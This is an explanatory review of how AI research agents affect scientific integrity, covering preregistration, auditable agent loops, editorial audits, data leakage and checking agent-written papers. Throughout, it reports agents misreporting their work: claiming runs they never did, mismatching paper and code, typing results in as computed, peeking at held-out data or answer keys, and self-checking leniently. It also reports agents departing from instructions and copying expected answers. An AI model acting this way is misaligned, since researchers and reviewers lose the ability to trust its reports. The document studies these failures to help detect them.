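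The evidence for ordinary preregistration, without the journal's commitment, is mixed. Vaccaro takes the early studies as a sign that it works, and Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found much smaller effects in preregistered psychology papers. However, van den Akker and colleagues (2024) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and found no lower share of positive results in the preregistered group. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 16,000 test statistics from randomised trials. They found fewer signs of p-hacking only when registration came with a detailed analysis plan, since a vague plan still lets researchers choose among many analyses after seeing the data.

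Researchers also often depart from their plans. Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* and found that only two had followed the plan completely. Only one of the others disclosed every departure. Many departures are sensible, such as changing an exclusion rule that turns out to remove half the sample, but readers need to know about them to judge the p-value.

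### Plans that an agent can test first

Preregistration depends on the researcher not yet knowing how the plan will turn out. When the data already exist, an agent makes it easy to find out first. Someone with the minimum-wage data could run a session in 15 minutes for a couple of dollars, find a significant result, write a plan that leads to it and register the plan the same afternoon. The result would be worthless as evidence even though the plan's timestamp was genuine.

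This trick doesn't work on data that nobody has collected yet. If the ministry registers its plan before the 12-month follow-up survey, nobody can compute the result in advance.

Agents also make it easier to preregister an analysis precisely. Human researchers usually write their plans in prose, and two competent people can turn the same paragraph into different regressions. With an agent, the researcher can register the exact prompt, model version and code. A content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, then reveals any later change.

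Registering a prompt does not determine which analyses the model will run. Gunsilius and colleagues wrote one request in advance and gave it to every session, and GPT-6-Luna still reported a significant effect in 98% of the simulated trials without effects. A registered prompt does make replays possible, because they require an unchanged request. However, a company can withdraw or alter a hosted model before anyone reruns it.

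Registering the finished code fixes the analysis itself. When Luna's programs ran on fresh data, their false-positive rate was close to 5%. An agent could write and debug such a script on made-up data while the ministry waits for its survey. A test named in advance also found more of the real effects in the simulated trials than the replay test did. However, the agent can react to surprises in the real data only in analyses that the paper labels as exploratory.

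### What to declare for experiments on agents

Vaccaro's 2026 proposal concerns experiments in which agents are the subjects. For example, a researcher might test whether a language model shows anchoring, the human tendency to give a higher estimate after seeing a high number. Vaccaro simulated this experiment with 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring, so a researcher could have published either result.

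Under the proposal, researchers declare the following before collecting any data:

- the exact model version, the date of access, the settings that control randomness, and the limits on length and retries
- the full text of every prompt
- the pilot history, including how many prompts and models they tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it
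- how they will treat refusals and malformed answers, and the prompt and version of any model that scores the answers
- every model and prompt variant in any robustness check, with a promise to report them all

Researchers who preregister a study also confirm that data collection hasn't begun. The design can change during the study if the plan includes the rule for changing it. For instance, researchers may state that they will give the model 500 more tokens of context if its accuracy in a pilot falls below 20%. Afterwards, they disclose any departures from the plan and label unplanned analyses as exploratory.

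Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubted the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, since cost no longer limits the search for results. This is right, but the low cost also makes preregistration less effective. A researcher can generate the data privately at any time, so no survey date proves that the plan came first, and readers must trust the researcher's account of any pilots. Vaccaro accepts that people can lie but argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

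The same list would suit agents that analyse data, with the folder's contents and the agent's tools added.

### The Philadelphia Fed protocol

When the researcher wants the agent to search, a plan that fixes the analysis is no use. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia in August, instead fixes the limits of the search and records what happens inside them. The protocol, adapted from open-source software by Andrej Karpathy, uses four files:

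1. **Instructions** state the goal, the rules and the number of attempts.
2. **An evaluator**, which the agent may not change, runs each attempt on the same data and returns one score.
3. **A script** holds the method. It is the only file the agent may edit.
4. **A log** lists every attempt with its score and whether the agent kept it, discarded it or saw it crash.

The agent edits the script, runs the evaluator, records the score, and keeps the change only if the score improves. When the search is over, the researcher scores the final script once on a holdout that was never in the agent's folder. (Holdouts that survive repeated questions need the extra machinery of Thresholdout or the Ladder.)

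Shin tried this on a problem from his earlier work with Francis Diebold, which was how to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro-area growth into one forecast. A plain average is notoriously hard to beat. Diebold and Shin had proposed peLASSO, a method that uses the lasso to pick forecasters and then pulls their weights towards equality, but they had no good rule for setting its two penalties without hindsight. Shin asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, to find such a rule.

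Three independent searches made 661 attempts in total. The score was the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared forecast error. The table divides this by the plain average's error, so lower is better.

| Method | Search data, 2000–2016 | Holdout, 2017–2025 | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| peLASSO, penalties set with hindsight | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.960 |
| Best earlier averaging rule on the search data | 0.916 | 0.974 | 1.020 |
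| Agent, run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| Agent, run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| Agent, run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Run 2 halved the error on the search data and cut it by 19% on the holdout. Run 3 did better than run 1 on the search data but worse than the plain average on the holdout. Without the holdout, nobody could have told which of the three gains would last. However, the holdout has only 36 quarters, and even run 2's advantage has a one-sided p-value of 0.13.

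The logs also show that the agents departed from the assignment. The instructions prohibited combining peLASSO with other methods but also encouraged "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. Run 2 ended up with a different method, which ranked forecasters by recent accuracy, took the median of the best and corrected for the latest error. Run 1 weighted forecasters by their errors over two quarters, raised to the power of −14. Other things being equal, a forecaster whose errors were 10% larger than another's got about a quarter as much weight. A reader who saw only the final scores would think the agents had learned to tune peLASSO.

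Shin warns that the model may have memorised the holdout years from its training data, and that the protocol does not replace post-selection inference. The protocol also needs a score that is safe to optimise. Forecast error qualifies because forecasts can eventually be checked against actual outcomes. The ministry has no such score for the effect of training, and an evaluator that returned the p-value would automate p-hacking. The ministry could still use the loop for the two prediction models in debiased machine learning, because their scores don't depend on the effect.

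### Asking the agent to refute the claim

An agent can also search for reasons to doubt a result. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (April 2026), Fa and Culjak proposed that any claim from agent-assisted analysis of existing data should come with the best attempt to refute it. Such attempts used to take a lot of work, but agents make them almost effortless. Under the proposal, journals would require a runnable analysis package, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute the main claim.

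To show the danger, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. One had to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded using methods that the researchers consider defensible. The first agent estimated that each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower), while the second found no significant relationship.

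The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the same units, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent's analysis was less precise and could not detect so small an effect.

A reviewer's agent told to refute a claim could try different specifications until one gives a non-significant result. Sound specifications often miss a weak but real effect, so such a result is only weak evidence against the claim. A placebo test is more informative. Gao and Xiao's reanalysis included one, which found an "effect" before the treatment had happened.

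Fa and Culjak themselves don't think more analysis is enough. They would treat an agent's findings as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them.

### Limiting what the agent may claim

Brain Researcher, a system for analysing brain scans, applies a related idea by deciding which claims a result supports. Russell Poldrack's team at Stanford describes it in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, August 2026).

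Before an analysis, the researcher can seal a commitment card that lists the question, the permitted alternatives and the criteria for success, along with a content hash. Afterwards, the system writes a claim card listing the checks the result passed and failed. The system labels each claim accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. For example, if a difference between two patient groups appears in only some of the permitted specifications, the claim is labeled "qualified" and the card lists the conditions.

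In a study of schizophrenia, the system ran 480 specifications. One hypothesis was that patients and controls differ more in the connections between brain networks than in those within them. Of the 24 distinct comparisons, 12 supported it. The result depended on how correlation was measured. All the comparisons using two common measures supported the hypothesis, and none using two other measures did. The system recorded the claim as qualified.

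The first version of that result was wrong. After a server fault, a general-purpose agent took over the scoring and counted every significant result as support, even those in the opposite direction, so support looked almost universal. The automated review missed the error, and a person found it by reading the code and outputs. The team then added a check on the direction of effects.

The system made its strongest use of new data in a study of an AI model that predicts brain responses to sound. The system screened many contrasts between types of sound and proposed one to follow up, and the researcher froze the hypothesis before testing it on new recordings. The predicted pattern appeared in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also appeared in three of four further sound collections, but that final test was inconclusive (corrected p = 0.40).

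Chen and colleagues also measured how much the system helped seven AI models. The share of tasks in which a model's first choice of tool was correct rose from 23.3% to 93.6%. Part of that gain came from the design of the comparison, since only the assisted models had the system's catalogue of tools. The share of claims with evidence that existed and supported them rose from 4.6% to 22.0%, so most claims still failed this test.

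Neither benchmark measures how often the system accepts a false finding. The closest test used 16 invalid cases that the team assembled. The review accepted none of them, but with so few cases the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as 19%. Gunsilius and colleagues gave ordinary agents data with no effects, but nobody has yet done this with Brain Researcher.

### What a log leaves out

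All these systems depend on records. A complete log is an improvement on the unreported specification searches that Leamer described. Reviewers can use it to detect departures from the planned analysis, identify the models to include in White's Reality Check, and discover that an agent ran 90 tests instead of one.

A log records what ran, but it doesn't establish why the agent chose the result it reported. For Luna's immigration finding, only the replays showed how much the choice depended on statistical significance. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably explain such choices either, because it can leave out what drove the answer.

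A log may also be incomplete in ways a reader can't see. In Shin's protocol, the agent writes its own log. The public archive holds the logs and final scripts but not the full code history, so outsiders can't rerun the discarded attempts.

A more basic problem is that a user can discard whole sessions. Someone could give an agent the same request ten times, delete nine folders and publish the tenth with its log. Every entry in that log would be accurate, but the reader would see only a tenth of the search. The company hosting the model could in principle confirm how many sessions an account had run, but the user could evade that check with a second account or a model on their own computer. Registering each session before it starts would help only if people registered all of them. It is harder to cheat with data the user doesn't yet have, because discarded sessions can't reveal anything about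 those data.

### Stricter thresholds

Journals could instead demand stronger evidence, on the assumption that authors have tried several analyses. But a threshold that allows for five analyses gives authors a reason to run ten.

McCloskey and Michaillat (2026), in *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, calculate a threshold that accounts for this response. Using data on medical research, they conclude that journals should set the significance level at one-fifth of its usual value, requiring p ≤ 0.01 instead of p ≤ 0.05.

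An earlier version, McCloskey and Michaillat's *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2020), sets out the model. A researcher keeps running independent tests until one is significant or the project ends, because funding runs out or a rival publishes first. Let s be the false-positive rate of each test and γ the chance of completing another attempt. The error rate e of the whole search then satisfies

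e = s + (1 − s) × γ × e.

The first test succeeds by luck with probability s. Otherwise the researcher gets another attempt with probability γ and is back at the start. Setting e to 0.05 gives

s = 0.05 × (1 − γ) / (1 − 0.05γ),

which is about 0.01 when γ is 0.81.

That value of γ, the chance of finishing another attempt, comes from a time when each attempt took months, whereas an agent finishes one in minutes. If γ is 0.99, the required p-value falls to about 0.0005, or a t-statistic of 3.5. At that threshold, even a test named in advance would detect the smaller effect in the employment trial only about a quarter of the time, compared with 80% at the usual threshold. This overstates the correction needed, because specifications tried on the same data are correlated. Still, no single threshold can suit both an author who ran one registered test and an author who ran a thousand.

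### Letting the editor choose the checks

Economists usually reassure editors with a table of robustness checks. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres argued in a 2026 paper that such tables lose their value when checks become easy to run. A blog post by dyb, *editorial screening when science is cheap*, summarises their estimates. An agent took 14 minutes to do a reanalysis that took the fastest human team 40 hours, which makes searching about 172 times faster. To screen out false findings as well as before, a journal would have to ask for about 7,000 favourable checks instead of 50. According to the post, Fishman and Sekeres use that number to show that counting checks no longer works, and do not propose it as a policy.

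Sekeres uses a simpler model in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*. Suppose a journal requires three favourable checks, and each independent check of a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of coming out favourable. An author who can run ten checks has about a 1% chance of finding at least three favourable ones, and an author who can run 100 has an 88% chance. In both cases, the submitted paper would show the same table of three favourable checks.

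To remedy this, he proposes that the editor draw the checks at random from a list of reasonable analyses that existed before anyone saw the results. If one hypothesis in ten is true and a check has 80% power, a single favourable check chosen this way raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 64%, however many analyses the author ran privately. Further checks that use data from the same people add less than the model implies.

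The audit also takes the hypothesis as given, as Sekeres acknowledges. An agent could try all 18 outcomes in the employment trial, find one for which nearly every specification happens to be favourable, and submit that outcome with an honest list. A random audit would pass it. The list therefore has to cover the choice of outcome too, but the editor can't be sure it does when the author already holds the data.

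Editors would have to do this while their workload grows. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that submissions to *Organization Science* have risen 42% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Asking authors for longer papers would make things worse, according to the model in *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), because extra material is easy to draft but reviewers still have to read it. Automated screening could reduce the workload, but *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026) points out that authors can run the same tool first and fix whatever it flags without improving the research. An audit drawn at random after submission is harder to prepare for, and it takes the editor very little effort because the agent's code already exists.

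## Leakage, faulty code and invented results

An editor who picks robustness checks at random and a researcher who replays an agent to correct its p-value must both still assume that the agent ran the analysis it describes. That assumption held for stepwise software, which might keep the wrong variables but printed coefficients from a regression it had fitted. A research agent writes the code, prepares the data and then writes the report separately, so the report can describe something the code never did.

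### Leakage

A single column can cause leakage by giving a model information it would not have in real use. Suppose the employment office's table of past applicants includes the date each person's benefit claim closed, which staff fill in when somebody finds work. A model trained on this table to forecast joblessness will predict it whenever the date is blank, and it will nearly always be right about past applicants. For new applicants the date is always blank, so the model will predict that all of them will be jobless. If half of them find work, it will be right half the time. A holdout would not reveal the problem, because it would come from the same table, with the closing dates already filled in.

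Researchers made such mistakes long before they had agents. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan listed 294 papers from 17 fields with documented leakage. Some had used variables recorded after the outcome, like the closing date. Others had prepared the data before splitting it into training and test sets. For example, when few people in a dataset have the outcome of interest, researchers often add artificial cases that resemble the rare ones. If they do this before the split, near-copies of training cases end up in the test set.

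The survey's companion site, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, also describes Kapoor and Narayanan's own code reviews. In research on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to beat a decades-old statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once the pair removed leaks that nobody could have found by reading the papers.

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured the damage by adding one leak at a time to models for eight datasets. It scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. The largest rise in AUC, 2.4 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 4.9), came from replacing each category, such as a person's town, with the average outcome in that category. The average included the test cases, so their outcomes leaked into the model. Choosing variables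 using the whole dataset added 1.9 points, and duplicate records added 1.5. These gains are modest, but the best models in a search often differ by less, so a leak can easily change which one is selected.

Any search for a high score therefore tends to find leaks. *LeakBench* (2026) tested this on clinical predictions. Forward selection and an AutoML system both picked leaking variables, and the systems with the highest apparent scores were the ones that failed the audit. Four language models also picked leaking variables, whether or not the prompt stressed accuracy. On data from 430,731 real hospital admissions, agents chose variables such as length of stay, which isn't known when the prediction has to be made. In one comparison on records from several hospitals, a score that rewards correct alarms about rare events was 0.28 with the leak and 0.14 without it.

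### Papers that do not match the work

Leakage inflates a score that the code did produce, but an agent's paper can also misreport the work itself. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, most of them from US national laboratories. Scientists who had written the original papers proposed the directions and listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. The agents received these conditions along with the original data and code. They had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times to improve their work.

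None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. A paper could have several defects:

| Defect | Papers with it (of 135) |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent did not do | 68 |
| Agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
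| Misreported results for the baseline method | 15 |
| Results typed into the code and presented as computed | 2 |

The check is strict, since a paper fails if it misses just one of about 18 criteria. But even if papers could miss up to a tenth of the criteria, 104 would still fail. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

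GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, so its own high score calls for some caution. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, while the original judge had passed six. Both judges rated the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the ranking, but the figure of 114 depends on which model is the judge.

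Agents often failed to notice their own omissions. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch script covered them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, but took the list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although the agent had never started four of the planned runs. Lee and colleagues read the logs behind 64 papers and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

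### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that outright invention was uncommon among these failures. They checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand, and 53 of the reported results lacked support. Of those 53, 47 did appear in the agent's files, but for a different run, method or measure. One paper presented a standard deviation as an average error. Another said its method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the 1.57 in the files was a running time in seconds. The other six numbers had no source at all, though the agent may have calculated some of them without saving them.

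*OmicsBench* (2026), a test of agents on genetic and related data, also found that only a minority of failures involved invented results. Made-up or placeholder output accounted for 20% of Grok 4.3's failures and at most 7% of any other agent's.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that an automatic check that only searches the agent's files for each number reported in a paper accepts 87 to 95% of the unsupported ones. They wrote a stricter program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the results file. To rule out coincidence, it repeats the comparison with ten nearby values, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the reported number only if the labels match well enough and the number scores higher than all ten.

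Human checkers agreed with 78 of the program's 85 certifications. However, the program certified only about a quarter of all the results, and most of the others were also correct, so a missing certificate is not a sign of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence accepted nearly all the correct numbers but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. They were right about 51 of the 52 numbers they both accepted.

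Even perfectly tracing each reported number to its run would not reveal selection, because a number can come from the right run and still be the best of many. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a case study by Owen in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning this only in passing or not at all.

### Agents as checkers

Agents look better in a much larger experiment from November 2026, at least when they check finished work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the preprint, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. For twelve weeks, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

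That result is consistent with 114 failures out of 135 because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a paper reports an average over ten runs, but the agent did only nine. Recomputing the average from the nine saved files gives exactly the published number, so the paper passes an audit of its outputs, but it fails when a judge compares it with the code and logs.

Agents in the agent society also made mistakes in their papers. They had founded a journal, and its agent editor read the code behind three submissions. In each, the code did not match the claims. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

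Other differences probably helped the society's record. Its agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files, whereas the agents in *Into the Unknown* were told to make their numbers traceable but had no shared system for it. The society's agents also often studied test problems they had built themselves, and they eventually got equal credit for negative and positive results. An agent working from a scientist's fixed list of conditions has to admit each one it misses, so it has more chances to overstate. No experiment has varied these features separately, so their relative importance is unknown.

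Close human supervision may also matter. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two projects in which the researchers reviewed all the code and the raw model calls. They found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results.

The checkers in the society were reliable only when they ran or read code. Referees who saw just the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections barely distinguished broken drafts from corrected ones. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, so written objections are worth testing.

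Running the code doesn't correct a misinterpretation of its results either. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

### Rerunning published work

When the original data and code are available, agents can do much of the work of reproducing a result. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, gave two agents 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and reproduced every tested result for 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3, got 62.1% of the tasks right and reproduced every tested result for 36% of the papers. Much of Codex's trouble came from missing software packages and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer.

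These rates apply to papers whose materials work. Except for ten deliberately impossible tasks, the researchers included only results that were identical in three manual runs. Both agents recognised all ten impossible tasks when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's score on those tasks dropped to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the expected number from the paper. An agent checking a result should therefore not see the published result first.

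A failed reproduction is hard to interpret when the material is less carefully chosen. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) classified 420 claims that agents had failed to reproduce, taken from 20 papers. Missing or altered data explained 60% of the failures, and 11% arose because the original paper didn't fully specify the analysis. Another 11% came from the checking agent's own mistakes, such as selecting the wrong group of patients.

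Autonomous research systems often don't release enough for anyone to rerun their work exactly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% release code but only 38% release the random seeds and the traces of what the agent did.

Scientists who use AI to write code mostly check it in ways that would miss a mistake that triggers no error message, such as counting people who skipped a follow-up survey as jobless. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports a survey in which 53% described running the code to see whether it worked. Only 19% mentioned reading it, and 3% mentioned automated tests.

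### When every run makes the same mistake

Having several fresh agents do the analysis and comparing their answers can catch such errors only if the agents make different mistakes. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 12 years of records from a London eye hospital, for which there was already a published analysis with code. In two of the agent's three operating modes, all six runs left out the same 184 of 5,978 eyes because the agent's code used "greater than" where the original used "greater than or equal to".

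If six analysts each had an independent 20% chance of making this mistake, all six would make it in only about one in 16,000 studies. The runs were separate sessions, but they used the same model and so tended to make the same mistakes. Taking a vote among them would not have caught the error, because they all gave the same wrong number.

When the researchers gave the agent more detailed instructions, in the form of a full analysis plan, it selected the correct eyes in nearly all the completed runs. But it also included the number of injections in the statistical model, although the researchers had told it not to and explained why. The main estimate was 12 to 15% too low in four of the eight completed runs. When the agent wrote its own plans, one of the two best excluded the number of injections, but the code written from that plan included it.

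The study covers one dataset and one model that newer models have since replaced, so its error rates may be out of date. Its warning about agreement between runs applies to any group of agents built on the same model. The published analysis itself violated an assumption of its statistical method. None of the agents tested that assumption in the original runs, but when the researchers asked for the test, the agent carried it out in 17 of 18 runs.

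An agent can run a diagnostic test and still not act on the result. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes cases in which a diagnostic test should stop the planned analysis. Experts examined 32 cases that agents had handled wrongly, and in 17 of them the final report made a claim that the test had ruled out.

### What each check can detect

Reading only the finished report is the weakest check. The AI and human reviewers who passed most of the opposed-persona analyses saw only a summary of each specification, about as detailed as a published paper, and could not see the other 99 models that each agent had fitted. Miao and colleagues found no significant difference in AI pass rates between the opposing sides. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another about which analyses had serious errors.

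Readers with access to the code and data can check a paper more thoroughly, especially if they know the subject. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a genetics project in which an agent had to identify families of related genes. The agent grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so every gene beginning with "CD" went into one family. The code ran and would have given the same answer every time. Agents that audited the work later found the mistake, which undermined that round's conclusion.

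The table applies the checks to possible faults in the employment study.

| Fault | Rerunning the saved code | Reading the code and records | Fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run produced the reported number | Detects it | Detects it | May contradict the number but can't show why |
| The report presents the earnings result as the employment result | Detects it if the checker traces the number to its run | Detects it | May contradict the number but can't show why |
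| The code counts people who skipped the survey as jobless | Misses it | Detects it | Misses it if the same code runs again |
| The forecast uses the date the benefit claim closed | Misses it | Detects it if the reader knows when staff enter the date | Detects it if the model makes its forecasts before anyone finds work |
| The agent reported the best of 18 outcomes | Misses it | Can show that the agent searched, but not how much the result influenced its choice | Usually detects it, because a lucky result seldom recurs |

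Of these checks, only fresh data properly test a selected result, but they don't protect against a coding error that the new analysis repeats. A ministry that pays for a second trial should have someone rewrite the analysis code from the written plan without seeing the original program. A person or a model from another company is more likely to make different mistakes, while another session with the same model may well make the same one. Any disagreement between the two programs shows the ministry where to look for errors. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) proposes that trusted groups publicly certify results they have regenerated with several agents, but accepts that even those agents could all share a bug.
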